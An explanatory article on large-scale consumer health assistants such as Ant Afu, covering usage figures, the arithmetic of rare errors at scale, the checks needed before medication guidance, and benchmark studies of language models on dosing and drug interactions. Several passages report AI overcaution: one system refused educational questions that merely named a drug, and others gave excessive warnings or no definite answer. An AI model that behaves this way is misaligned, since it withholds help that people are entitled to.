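# Health assistants used by tens of millions: safety requirements for medication guidance and chronic disease follow-up

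## What are these health assistants, and what does their size change?

A health assistant is a consumer AI system that answers questions about health and may also keep records, send reminders or arrange care. People type or speak a question, or photograph a laboratory report, and a language model writes a reply within seconds. Symptom checkers and search engines did part of this work for years, but the lasting record is newer. Some assistants now store what a person told them months ago, take in data from the person's watch or glucose meter, and send unprompted messages.

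Ant Afu is the largest assistant built only for health, by the count of its maker, Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment app Alipay. Afu was answering about 20 million questions a day in early December 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体's *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线*. At that volume, a mistake too rare for any single user to notice a pattern can still happen hundreds of times a day.

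### What Afu does, and what Ant says it does not do

Ant Group launched the app as AQ in June 2025 and renamed it Afu that December. It then had three parts. The first answered questions asked by text, voice or a photograph of a rash, test report or medicine packet, and its AI Clinic tool asked follow-up questions when people struggled to describe their symptoms. The second, a "health companion", stored what users logged about themselves and their relatives, copied heart rate, sleep and activity data from watches and home devices if the user consented, and sent daily reminders about goals the user had set. The third connected users to ordinary care. They could consult doctors online from a network of 300,000, book hospital appointments, order medicine and pay through the state medical insurance scheme.

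Users can also talk to chatbot versions of real physicians. Ant counted more than 500 in December 2025, and an AFP report in Digital Journal later put the number above 1,000.

Afu expanded its medicine features in June 2026. 财经网's *蚂蚁阿福升级拍药盒功能 药品真伪、使用方法一“拍”即知* (2026), a company-supplied article, reports that when a user photographs a medicine box, Afu checks whether the product is genuine, explains how much to take and when, and lists common side effects and reasons not to take it. Afu can also manage a family's medication plan and send reminders. Ant says that questions about medicines come especially from older people and people managing a chronic disease, who are also the most likely to be taking several medicines at once.

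By September the app was prompting users based on what it had stored about them. 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026) gives mild examples, such as too little protein this week or irregular sleep. Ant plans to go further. 凤凰网's *阿福用户已达1.5亿！* (2026) reports that in November Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, spoke of diet and exercise plans that change with an older patient's blood pressure and blood sugar, and of reminders and advice for people just out of hospital. Ant also introduced a wristband, a ring and live video that month. Yicai Global's *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* (2026) includes a short trial of the video function, in which Afu looked at a skin complaint, asked for more details and then made suggestions "for reference".

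Ant says that Afu does not diagnose or replace doctors, and that it is for everyday questions that do not yet need a hospital visit. The doctor chatbots cannot prescribe. In June 2026, Ant told the Chinese financial daily 证券时报 that the AI offers educational answers while a human doctor always leads diagnosis and treatment (*蚂蚁阿福试水“AI+医生”模式*). The same article reports that Afu's photo tool can now recognise more than 100 skin diseases. A user who sends a picture of a rash and gets back the name of a disease may see little difference between that and a diagnosis.

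Miranda Qianyu Wang, an ethicist at Durham University, makes this case at more length in *The ethics of Ant Afu* (Wang, 2026). She points to the doctor doubles, which show the physician's photograph and hold simulated phone calls in a voice modelled on the physician's. She expects legal disclaimers to have little effect compared with the experience of "seeing a doctor", especially where real doctors are scarce. Her piece is an argument about design and has no data on what users believe. One user interviewed by China Daily, identified as Zhang, said that using the app "feels like having a family doctor at home" and that Afu had suggested when to see a real doctor.

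After Afu answers a question about skin, Ant lets the user ask a doctor from a top-grade hospital to review the answer, free for now and up to three times a day. In Ant's trial, 15% of users chose this, and the doctors agreed with Afu more than 90% of the time. By November the service covered 16 departments, according to 雷峰网's *从“望闻问切”到开源模型，蚂蚁阿福加速打通AI健康服务闭环*, and Gu Jinjie, who leads Ant's medical models, said that over half of the disagreements had to do with Afu lacking information. These percentages don't measure the app's overall error rate, because they come from users who had doubts and asked for a review, and because a doctor can disagree with an answer that would have done no harm.

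### How many people use it

Reports about Afu mix two counts. Monthly active users are the people who use the app in a given month. Total users are all the people who have ever used it, including those who tried it once and left.

In December 2025, Ant reported 15 million monthly users and more than 5 million questions a day. At the end of January, Wang gave nearly 30 million active users and over 10 million queries a day. China Daily reported in May 2026 that the service handled over 10 million consultations a day and had about three times as many monthly users, or roughly 30 million.

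Ant Afu's total number of users passed 100 million during the Spring Festival holiday, by 23 February 2026, according to 新浪科技's *蚂蚁集团：支付宝“AI付”、蚂蚁阿福App用户数双破亿* (2026). On 10 September, an Ant vice president put the total at 150 million, with nearly 20 million consultations a day. The company repeated the 150 million figure on 3 December, when it announced an international version in Africa.

The figures of 15 million and 150 million therefore do not show that Afu grew tenfold in a year. The monthly figure for late 2026 is not public, but the research firm QuestMobile's ranking of China's AI apps for May 2026 gives a rough ceiling for the spring. The third-largest app, DeepSeek, had 130 million monthly users (TechNode, 2026). Afu was not in the top three, so it had fewer than that, provided that QuestMobile included it in the ranking. Daily volume is a better measure of growth. It roughly quadrupled,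 from 5 million to 20 million, although some reports count questions and others count consultations, and one consultation may include several questions. All of the Afu figures come from Ant.

In September, 55% of users lived in third-tier or smaller cities, outside China's main urban centres, 25% were older people, and 16% of consultations took place in the small hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿福冲上1.5亿用户，健康AI的“国民级”之路是怎么走出来的？* (2026). Applied to the total numbers of users and consultations, these shares give over 80 million people outside the larger cities, some 37 million older users, and about 3 million consultations a night.

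The pattern does not seem unique to Afu. JD Health, the health arm of a large online retailer, found that 55.69% of its AI doctor's users came from the smaller cities and that 16.77% of consultations took place in the small hours. 虎嗅网's *1.5亿人在向它问诊，它还没赚到一分钱* (2026) compares the two companies and concludes that demand has led both to serve people whom no earlier service had been cheap enough to reach.

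### Three other systems

ChatGPT gives health answers to more people than Afu does, although it is a general chatbot. Over 300 million people a week ask it about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). That announcement, on 23 July, introduced Health in ChatGPT, a much narrower feature that lets adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that answers can draw on them. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using them. OpenAI did not say how many people have connected their data, but the number must be far below 300 million because the feature was only starting to reach adults in one country.

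In January 2026, Amazon added its Health AI assistant to the app of One Medical, its primary care business, to explain laboratory results, book appointments and manage medicines. In March it opened the assistant to every US customer, with no membership needed (The Next Web, *Amazon’s Health AI is now open to all US customers*, 2026). The assistant looks up a person's diagnoses, medicines and history through state health information exchanges, the networks US hospitals and clinics use to share records, and it can pass the person to a licensed professional (Fierce Healthcare, *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website, expands free virtual care*).

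Ping An Good Doctor belongs to one of China's biggest insurers. In June, the company announced that its AI doctor was now in the group's insurance, banking and motoring apps, "reaching 90 million monthly active users" (Ping An Good Doctor, 2026). That is the audience of those apps, and far fewer people may consult the AI doctor. The company also says that licensed physicians review all the AI's diagnosis and treatment suggestions, and that the AI can respond in three seconds. No physician can review a case that quickly, so either the review happens after the first reply or some replies are not reviewed.

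China has several more services of this kind. *China's AI-Enabled Consumer Health Ecosystems* (Athni, 2026) surveys four of them and reports that JD Health handles more than 500,000 AI consultations a day. That is a large number by medical standards, but about a fortieth of Afu's daily total.

### Three terms and one patient

Imagine a 64-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a disease in which blood sugar stays too high. She lives in a small city and takes two kinds of tablet, one of which can lower her blood sugar too much if she does not eat.

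A woman who cannot keep food down asks her health assistant whether she should still take her tablets. Whatever it replies is medication guidance, which means anything the assistant says about taking, combining, changing or stopping a medicine. The term includes reading out the dose on a photographed box and remarking in passing that a cold remedy should be fine with her other tablets.

Follow-up is repeated contact with a person about a known condition, whether the person or the assistant starts it. For example, the assistant might send a user an unprompted message on Monday asking for her blood sugar before breakfast. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the skin, can make some of these questions unnecessary. Yu Caihao, an executive at the device maker Yuwell, says that with such data in the health record, Afu can tell a user that today's milk tea kept their blood sugar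 high for four hours.

Her patient profile is the assistant's lasting record of her: the diabetes, both tablets and their doses, an allergy to penicillin, her last kidney test, and the fact that she lives alone. The reply about the stomach upset depends on this profile, because the safe answer differs between the two diabetes tablets. If the profile still lists a tablet that her doctor replaced in the spring, the assistant may give a competent answer about the wrong drug. OpenAI warns its users that a medicine may remain listed after a person has stopped taking it.

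### The arithmetic of size

Suppose a fraction *p* of answers is harmful, meaning that following them could seriously harm a person. Over *n* answers, the expected number of harmful ones is *n* × *p*. The rates below are assumptions chosen to illustrate this calculation, not measurements of Afu or any other system.

With *p* at one in 100,000 and 20 million answers a day, the expected number of harmful answers is 200 a day, or 73,000 a year. Not all of these would injure anyone, because some people ignore the advice, some ask a pharmacist, and some are lucky. If one harmful answer in ten led to an injury, which is also an assumed figure, there would be 20 injuries a day. These would be spread over a country of 1.4 billion people, so no hospital would see enough of them to suspect a common cause.

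A user's risk of getting a harmful answer builds up over time. Someone who asks two medication questions a week asks 520 in five years. If each answer independently has a chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^520, or about 5% when *p* is one in 10,000. Among a million people who ask at that rate, about 50,000 would get at least one harmful answer in five years.

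| Assumed rate of harmful answers | Expected per day at 20 million answers | Chance of at least one in 520 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.05% |

Two questions a week is more than most people ask. Twenty million questions a day from 150 million total users is about one question per user per week, on any health topic. But that total includes people who have stopped using the assistant, and those who stay and ask about medicines are disproportionately old or chronically ill, so two questions a week is plausible for them. The table also shows why a system that looks excellent in a demonstration may not be good enough. A reviewer who found nothing wrong in 1,000 answers could hardly tell whether the system belonged in the first row or the last, yet those rows differ by nearly 20,000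 harmful answers a day.

Size also limits how many answers doctors can check. The reporter who tried Afu's doctor check got a reply in about two minutes. If each review took a doctor two minutes, checking all 20 million answers would take some 83,000 doctors a full eight-hour day. That is about one in fifty of China's just over 4 million physicians. Reviewing 15% of answers, the share of trial users who asked for it, would still take about 12,500. Most answers will therefore reach people without a clinician's review, and the software itself has to identify the cases that need one.

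### Why the errors come together

The formula for the single user assumed that errors are independent, like throws of a die. If errors were independent across the whole system, the number of harmful answers per day would at least be steady. With an average of 200, it would typically vary by about 14 either way and almost never exceed 250.

An error in one piece of software can affect all its users at once. Everyone who uses the same version of a model gets answers from the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output), and the company replaces that version for everybody at around the same time. OpenAI says that a single model, GPT-5.5 Instant, "brought frontier health intelligence to all free users". If that model had been worse at some kind of question, the same users would have received the worse model. Shared data carry a similar risk. Afu's answers about medicines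 now draw on data from a national drug regulatory centre, which should make them more reliable on the whole, but a wrong entry, or a correct one that the software processes incorrectly, would affect everyone who asks about that drug.

Suppose also that a new version gives a harmful answer to one question about a common medicine, and that this question makes up one in 2,000 of all those asked. At 20 million questions a day, the assistant would give 10,000 harmful answers a day, fifty times the 200 in the earlier case, and 70,000 if nobody noticed for a week. A test on 2,000 randomly drawn questions would include this question about once.

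Correlation also changes who bears the risk. An average rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 might mean that all users face the same small chance. It might also mean that 99 users in 100 face none, while one answer in 100 is harmful for the remaining user, who takes a particular pair of medicines. Over 520 questions, about 5% of people in the first case get at least one harmful answer. In the second case only about 1% do, but anyone who takes that pair has a chance of over 99%. A company that watches only the average cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to look at error rates by medicine, condition and kind of user.

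A human doctor can also have a blind spot and may repeat the same mistake for years, but the mistake affects only that doctor's patients, and colleagues probably do not share it. Software has one large advantage. When a company finds a fault, it can correct it for everyone within hours, which no one has ever managed with a profession of 4 million people. The benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the fault.

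### People who have no doctor to ask

Any case against the assistants has to consider what their users would do without them. Athni describes a shortage of physicians in China, large differences in hospital quality between city and countryside, and outpatient departments with some of the highest patient volumes in the world. City News Service's *Suffering Insomnia?* cites World Health Organization estimates of a global shortage of about 5 million health workers now and 10 million by 2030. Huxiu's article comparing Afu with JD Health describes the gap in care at night, when the big hospitals run only their emergency departments and the neighbourhood clinics are closed, so a parent whose child has a fever has nobody to ask.

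Benefits also grow with the number of answers. If one answer in 10,000 sent someone to hospital who needed to go but would otherwise have stayed at home, 20 million answers a day would do this 2,000 times. That benefit would far outweigh the harm from 200 harmful answers, but swapping the two assumed rates would reverse the result. A fair comparison would compare the assistant with what people do without it, which may be to ask a relative, search the web, or wait until morning.

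Ant's public evidence of benefit does not settle this. The most prominent result comes from a weight-loss campaign in which 2.75 million participants had lost a total of more than 2.5 million kilograms by September, a little under a kilogram each. There was no comparison group, and people who join a weight-loss campaign already intend to lose weight. The campaign does suggest that the app can get very large numbers of people to act, which is reason both to hope it does good and to care about what it tells them.

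The people who benefit most from these assistants are largely the same people who are most at risk from their errors. A patient in Shanghai who gets a doubtful answer about a tablet can ask a specialist about it the same week. The woman of 64 in the small city gains more from having something to ask at all, but if the answer is wrong, there may be no one nearby to correct it.

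## What must an assistant check before it gives guidance about a medicine?

Before it gives guidance about a tablet, a health assistant needs to know which tablet it is, how strong it is, who it is for, and what else that person takes. Pharmacists usually ask for the same facts. The assistant needs them in roughly that order, because most checks depend on an earlier one. It can't look for interactions without a list of medicines, or compare a dose with its limit without knowing the strength of the tablet.

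The assistant must look for signs of an emergency before it makes these other checks. Someone whose lips are swelling after a first dose of an antibiotic needs an ambulance, and the assistant should say so before it asks about the strength of the capsule.

In most conversations, the assistant will lack some of the facts it needs. It can ask for them, give only advice that would be safe whatever the answer, or refer the person to someone who can find out. Assuming the most likely answer is dangerous. Most users have healthy kidneys, but an assistant that assumes this of everyone will be wrong about users with kidney problems, who need the check most.

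### The product and everything taken with it

The assistant needs a product's active ingredient, strength and form to identify it, not just the brand name. Tylenol, for example, is an American brand of paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US). *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the US label limits for two versions: ten tablets a day for Regular Strength, which contains 325 mg per tablet, and six caplets a day for Extra Strength, which contains 500 mg per caplet. Someone who applies the ten-tablet limit to Extra Strength takes 5,000 mg a day, which exceeds even the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg.

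Form matters because a slow-release tablet holds many hours' worth of a drug, and crushing it can release everything at once. A photograph of the box usually shows all three facts, along with the country of sale. If the person has only a loose tablet, the assistant should send them to a pharmacist rather than guess what it is from a description like "small, white and round".

The assistant needs a current list of the person's prescriptions, shop-bought medicines, herbal products and supplements, because the boxes they own may not match what they take. People tend to leave out painkillers they take only on bad days. Medicines they stopped recently can matter too, because some remain in the body for weeks. The list can come from the patient profile, from pharmacy or hospital records, or from the person. Stored lists go out of date, so it is worth asking what the person has taken this week.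 If they can't say, the assistant has no basis for telling them that a new medicine is safe with their others, but it can suggest bringing all the boxes to a pharmacy.

### Whether the medicine suits this person

The assistant needs to know which substance a person is allergic to and what reaction it caused, because a swollen throat after penicillin is much more serious than an upset stomach. An empty allergy field can mean that the person has no allergies or that nobody asked, so the software has to store these as different values. The check must also cover related drugs, since a penicillin allergy can make a cephalosporin, another kind of antibiotic, risky. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models still missed links of this kind after a first round of training on medication safety.

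An assistant must check each pair of medicines for interactions, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of medicines. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* medicines, so a person who takes eight has 28 pairs, and a ninth medicine adds eight more. The assistant also has to check for duplicate ingredients by looking up what each brand contains and adding up the amounts, because many cold remedies contain paracetamol. It should compare drug classes as well, because ibuprofen and naproxen are different substances with similar harms, and taking both adds to the risk.

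The kidneys and liver clear most drugs from the body. To judge how well the kidneys filter, the assistant needs a recent estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate from a blood test, and the date of that test. A healthy 25-year-old may never have had one, and the label's general advice is usually enough. If an older person, or anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure or heart failure, has no result on file, the assistant should treat kidney function as unknown and avoid approving any drug whose safe use depends on it. No single number measures liver function in the same way, so the assistant has to ask about liver disease, past test results and alcohol use.

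An assistant must first establish who will take the medicine, because age, weight, pregnancy and breastfeeding can each rule it out or change its dose. Many users ask on behalf of a parent or child, but the profile describes the account holder. If a mother asks about her son's fever and the assistant loads her profile, it will check the wrong age, weight and allergies.

### Dose limits

A label for a shop-bought painkiller sets a maximum single dose, a minimum gap between doses, a 24-hour total and usually a number of days, all of which can matter at once. Kousar and colleagues describe a real Reddit question about paracetamol. In its answer, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, approved taking 2,000 mg twice a day. That stays within the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit.

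Kousar and colleagues tested eight models on 230 questions of this sort, mostly from Reddit, about adults' use of paracetamol and ibuprofen. Two people used the US drug labels to classify the correct answer to each question as yes, no or ambiguous, and they agreed on 96.5% of the questions. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer was scored. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, compared with 49.6% for answering "no" to every question.

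For safety, the share of forbidden doses that a model approves matters more than its accuracy, and this share ranged from 14.0% to 60.5%. Two models with almost the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, approved 14.0% and 48.2% of forbidden doses. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 14.9%. It correctly refused another 48.2% and gave no definite answer on the rest, which is cautious but not much help to someone deciding whether to take a dose. It repeated its usual answer 93.6% of the time, so asking it again would rarely expose a mistake.

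The newer models were much better at noticing when a question left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose. GPT-5.6-terra noticed in 78.6% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 9.5%. Instructing the models to check dose, timing and missing information made them more careful but sometimes less accurate. Giving them the label facts made them more accurate, but it could also make them overlook what the person had not told them.

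That last result suggests that attaching a drug reference may not be enough to fix medication guidance. Checking these limits takes only simple arithmetic. Once the assistant has the product, the amounts and the times, ordinary code can add up the doses from the last 24 hours and compare the total with the label, without the one-in-seven error rate. The language model still has to extract those facts from the conversation and ask for any that are missing.

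### When the question leaves the facts out

People rarely supply the facts needed for these checks. "How can I quickly lower my blood pressure?" is a typical question, and it doesn't mention the person's age, diagnosis or medicines. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions like this to four public chatbots between September and December 2024. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health. Physicians then judged all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

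Reviewers rated 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. "Problematic" meant worse than what a specialist would write, which includes minor faults such as poor organisation. The stricter category, "unsafe", meant that some part of the answer could harm a person who acted on it. Reviewers rated 5.0% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe.

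The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. The chatbots nearly always replied immediately, but the reviewers counted this as a fault only when it spoiled the answer. Gemini answered the question about blood pressure by recommending potassium-rich foods, which are healthy for most people but can stop the heart of someone whose kidneys cannot remove potassium. Llama told a breastfeeding woman that most pain medicines are safe, though opioids can slow an infant's breathing. Several chatbots suggested giving water to babies, which can kill them.

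Only one physician judged each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues expect doctors to do far better than 5%, partly because they know the patient, but they did not measure this. The models are also two years old, and the results on missing dose information suggest that newer models detect gaps more often. An assistant with a patient profile also starts with more of the facts, but it must use them and still ask about anything that has changed since the last entry.

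### High-risk medicines

A high-risk medicine is one that can cause serious harm or death if someone takes the wrong dose, combines it with the wrong substance or stops it suddenly. Insulin, warfarin, opioids and methotrexate are standard examples. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day can be fatal.

The assistant needs a list of these medicines that pharmacists maintain and that software matches by ingredient. This safeguard should not depend on the language model, which probably knows that methotrexate is dangerous but may not bring it up in a particular conversation. A match should make every other check stricter. The assistant can answer a question about an antacid with one or two details missing, but if any are missing from a question about an insulin dose, it should send the person to a clinician. If it cannot identify the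 medicine, it should assume that the medicine is on the list.

### Inform, refer or treat as urgent

Once the checks are complete, the assistant may give information if it knows the facts that matter, has found no conflict and can stay within the medicine's label. It should refer the person to the prescriber when a check fails, when an important fact is still unknown, or when the answer would change a prescribed treatment. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, draws a similar line between educational information and clinical judgment. If the person describes an overdose, a severe reaction or symptoms of poisoning, the answer should begin with where to go for urgent care.

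Before referring someone to a prescriber, the assistant needs to know how soon the person can reach one. "Ask your doctor" is poor advice at 3 a.m. if the next dose is due at 7 a.m. The assistant should tell the person what to ask, how soon to ask it, and what to do about the medicine until then.

Referring every user to a professional would make the assistant useless, and checking too broadly can cause a similar problem. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system for answering health professionals' questions that compares drugs with the patient's condition before it writes a document such as a patient leaflet. If asked to translate advice to take loperamide for diarrhoea with a fever, where the drug can be dangerous, the system could refuse or add a warning. When the developers applied this check to every kind of task, the overall score dropped by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50, because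 the model began refusing educational questions that merely named a drug.

Spotting a problem is also easier than resolving it. *MDIA* cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which a language model detected clinical issues with 100% sensitivity but fully resolved only 46.9%. It failed mainly by applying guidelines rigidly, without regard to the patient.

### Example: ibuprofen after a fall in kidney function

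A 71-year-old man takes metformin for type 2 diabetes and lisinopril for high blood pressure. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that relax blood vessels. His profile contains an eGFR of 52 from last year and a new result of 28. Healthy young adults usually have 90 or more. He asks his health assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee.

Before an assistant tells someone how much ibuprofen to take, it must check whether they have kidney disease or high blood pressure. The packet dose in the United States is one 200 mg tablet every four to six hours, or two if one does not help, with a maximum of six a day. That dose could put some people with these conditions in hospital. Under the packet's own instructions, they should ask a doctor first. Khosravi and colleagues use ibuprofen as their opening example of a drug that is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone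 with impaired kidneys.

Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, makes ibuprofen riskier for his kidneys. The kidney needs pressure to filter blood. Ibuprofen narrows the small vessels that lead into the filter, and ACE inhibitors widen those that lead out, so together they can lower the pressure until filtering fails. The US label for lisinopril warns that painkillers of this type can further damage the kidneys of people who are old or whose kidneys are already weak, both of which are true of him.

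A better assistant would tell him not to take ibuprofen and suggest paracetamol, but that answer still leaves out the most important fact in his record, which he did not ask about. His eGFR has fallen from 52 to 28, so he should no longer take metformin, even though he may have taken it safely for years. The kidneys clear metformin, and when it builds up it can cause lactic acidosis, a rare and often fatal excess of acid in the blood. The US label rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30. It also advises doctors not to start the drug between 30 and 45, and to reconsider whether to continue it if a patient's eGFR falls below 45 during treatment.

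Limits may differ between countries, so the assistant must use the current label for the country where he lives. His lisinopril also needs a review, because the US label halves the usual starting dose for high blood pressure when kidney function is about this low, and the drug can raise potassium. In Draelos and colleagues' study, Gemini advised eating potassium-rich foods, which would be particularly bad for him.

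The fall also needs an explanation. If it happened over a few days, he may have an acute kidney injury and need care today. Vomiting, diarrhoea or a new medicine could have caused it, and so could ibuprofen, if he has already been taking it for the knee. The result could also be a laboratory error, or his wife's report uploaded to his account.

The assistant should ask when he had the test, whether he has been ill or is passing little urine, and whether he has already taken any ibuprofen. If he is short of breath, unusually drowsy, or has new muscle or stomach pain, he needs emergency care. Otherwise, the assistant should advise him not to take ibuprofen and to call the prescriber today about the metformin, the lisinopril and the new result, before his next metformin dose if possible. The assistant should not change his treatment itself, because stopping medicines without a plan can also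 be dangerous.

### Do language models use the patient's details?

Any leading model today could probably explain all of this if someone described the case and asked about metformin, but the assistant has to notice the problem unprompted, from two numbers in a profile.

Khosravi and colleagues built 5,001 scenarios covering 87 common medicines. Each scenario included a prescription and a patient profile of 20 fields, and models had to judge whether the prescription was safe for that patient and which of 17 kinds of risk applied. Without special training, the models barely used the profile, and removing it hardly changed their accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, was right 77.8% of the time but misclassified a third of the safe prescriptions as unsafe.

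Models trained to link each risk to a field in the patient's profile were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than models given the same training without profiles. Models did best when they wrote out their own check, listing the patient's evidence for each risk before giving a verdict. With this method, Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized model, reached 94.5% accuracy, caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe ones. Giving a model a ready-made check did not bring the same benefit.

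An AI model wrote these scenarios from drug references, and medical students reviewed about a tenth of them. Each scenario asks about a single recommended medicine. The man with the sore knee also needs his existing medicines checked against a new result, and a model could score very well on this test without ever doing that.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answer when the facts change. Some of its 467 questions come in pairs that differ in one detail about the patient, which determines whether a safety rule applies. Models did well when the detail pointed directly to a familiar danger, but struggled when it should have led them to narrow or withdraw a warning. In those cases they often mentioned the new detail in their reasoning and then gave the old answer. Keeping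 the warning is safe for ibuprofen at an eGFR of 28, but it could mean that someone whose kidneys have recovered goes without a useful drug.

### Recalling drug facts or looking them up

An assistant can get the documented metformin limit in two ways. The language model can generate the most likely answer from patterns it learned in training. Or the software can look up the limit in a drug database that pharmacists maintain, and the model can explain the result in plain words.

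A model that answers from memory covers almost everything, handles misspelled names and needs no licence. But it may state an invented fact as fluently as a true one, and its knowledge ends with its training data, so it can miss a label change from last month. Its answer can also vary from one attempt to the next.

Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested the recall of GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-70B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, on 750 scenarios checked by three pharmacists. Given one drug and two candidates, the models picked the interacting candidate 82% to 87% of the time. When the interacting pair was in a list of four to six drugs, they found it 69% to 80% of the time, and they missed roughly one in four of the pairs that nobody should combine. The list task is the more realistic one because a typical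 outpatient takes four to seven medicines.

Blotske and colleagues note that standard interaction software finds every interaction in its own database, which is true almost by definition. The study's answer key came from one such database, so the study could not have shown a model outperforming that software. The models it tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

A stronger model made the opposite mistake and warned too often. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked only for interactions that were major or ruled the combination out. It produced 726 warnings, about seven per patient. The interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians, rated 80 of these as that serious and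 listed no interaction for 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated serious enough to consider changing the treatment.

The study's headline sensitivity of 69.8% is best ignored because it measures whether GPT-5 and UpToDate gave serious interactions the same grade, not whether GPT-5 found them. The patient counts are also inconsistent. The median patient reportedly had no UpToDate interactions, yet 84 of the 101 had at least one serious one. The large number of warnings is clear enough without these figures. Intensive-care patients take unusual drugs and are closely monitored, so the numbers will not apply to people at home, but someone at home has no pharmacist to identify which of seven warnings matters.

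Databases can also have outdated entries or lack new or foreign products, and a lookup can fail because the software matched the wrong name. If a search finds nothing, the assistant should say that it found no information, not that there is no interaction. Experts also disagree about what belongs in a database. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* covers SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, and reports low agreement on which interactions exist and how severe they are. Drugs.com listed the most interactions and Micromedex the fewest.

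A database that lists every interaction will produce many trivial warnings, and people who see a warning with every answer learn to ignore them. Most interaction checkers grade their entries, from "no action needed" through "monitor" to "avoid". A consumer assistant can interrupt the user for the most serious grades, mention the middle ones when the user's profile makes them relevant, and omit the rest. Someone with clinical training has to set the threshold, because each increase removes some important warnings along with the trivial ones.

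In a sensible design, software looks up the product, its interactions and its limits, and compares them with the user's profile. The language model asks the user for missing facts and explains the result. The model should not be able to overrule a serious warning, but it can add a concern that is missing from the database.

### Doctors and models with the label in hand

Google's AMIE study gives the best measure of how much looking things up helps. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system in which one part talks to the patient and another reads clinical guidelines and writes a treatment plan with citations. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, to test the system's knowledge of medicines. Half come from US drug labels and half from the British National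 Formulary, the standard British drug reference.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model AMIE ran on at the time, drafted the questions. The team kept only the ones it answered correctly with the label and wrongly without it, and pharmacists then revised the wording and chose the right answers. Primary care doctors took the test first from memory and then with the label. The study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, and its supplement (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*) adds newer models.

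| Correct answers on RxQA | US half, from memory | US half, with labels | UK half, from memory | UK half, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 48.3% | 61.3% | 39.3% | 52.7% |
| AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59.0% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
| AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 76.3% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 73.1% | 74.7% | 58.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.7% | 76.3% | not tested | not tested |
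| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7% | 71.9% | not tested | not tested |

All scores rose with access to drug labels. The doctors gained 13 points, while GPT-5 gained fewer than five because it already answered more questions correctly without them. The UK half of RxQA covered a wider range of drugs, many of them less familiar, and all scores were lower there. For an assistant, looking up the label matters most for medicines that few people take and for facts that changed after the model's training, which RxQA was not designed to test.

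Even with the right label supplied, the best models got about a quarter of the US questions wrong. As in the dosing study, giving a model the right facts did not ensure a correct answer. The error rate in real use would not necessarily be the same, because the selection favoured hard questions. The doctors' scores are a poor guide to ordinary practice, where pharmacists check prescriptions, and no group of pharmacists took the test.

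The main part of the study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India. Patient actors played 100 cases over three text-chat visits each, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them. At the first visit, they judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the doctors', but the gap closed at later visits. They rated AMIE's treatments sufficiently precise 94% of the time and the doctors' 67% of the time. For a bacterial infection, AMIE would name the drug, dose and duration, whereas an earlier version might have suggested only "an antibiotic". Precision helps if the facts about the patient are right, but an exact dose based on an old kidney test result is more dangerous than vague advice to seek care.

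The setting favoured neither side entirely. The cases followed British guidelines, which the doctors knew less well, though they could look everything up. The visits were only a day or two apart, which Palepu and colleagues think made it easier for the doctors to remember their patients. The cases also had definite answers and lacked the long, contradictory records of real patients.

Referees raised further doubts in the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026). One thought that a doctor in a sample conversation behaved unlike a real one, which would make the comparison too easy for AMIE. The same referee worried about errors in AMIE's written reasoning that happened not to reach the final plan. Another pointed out that newer general models do about as well on RxQA without AMIE's additional components, as the table also shows. This is encouraging for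 companies building on such models, but it is unclear how much of AMIE's design they need.

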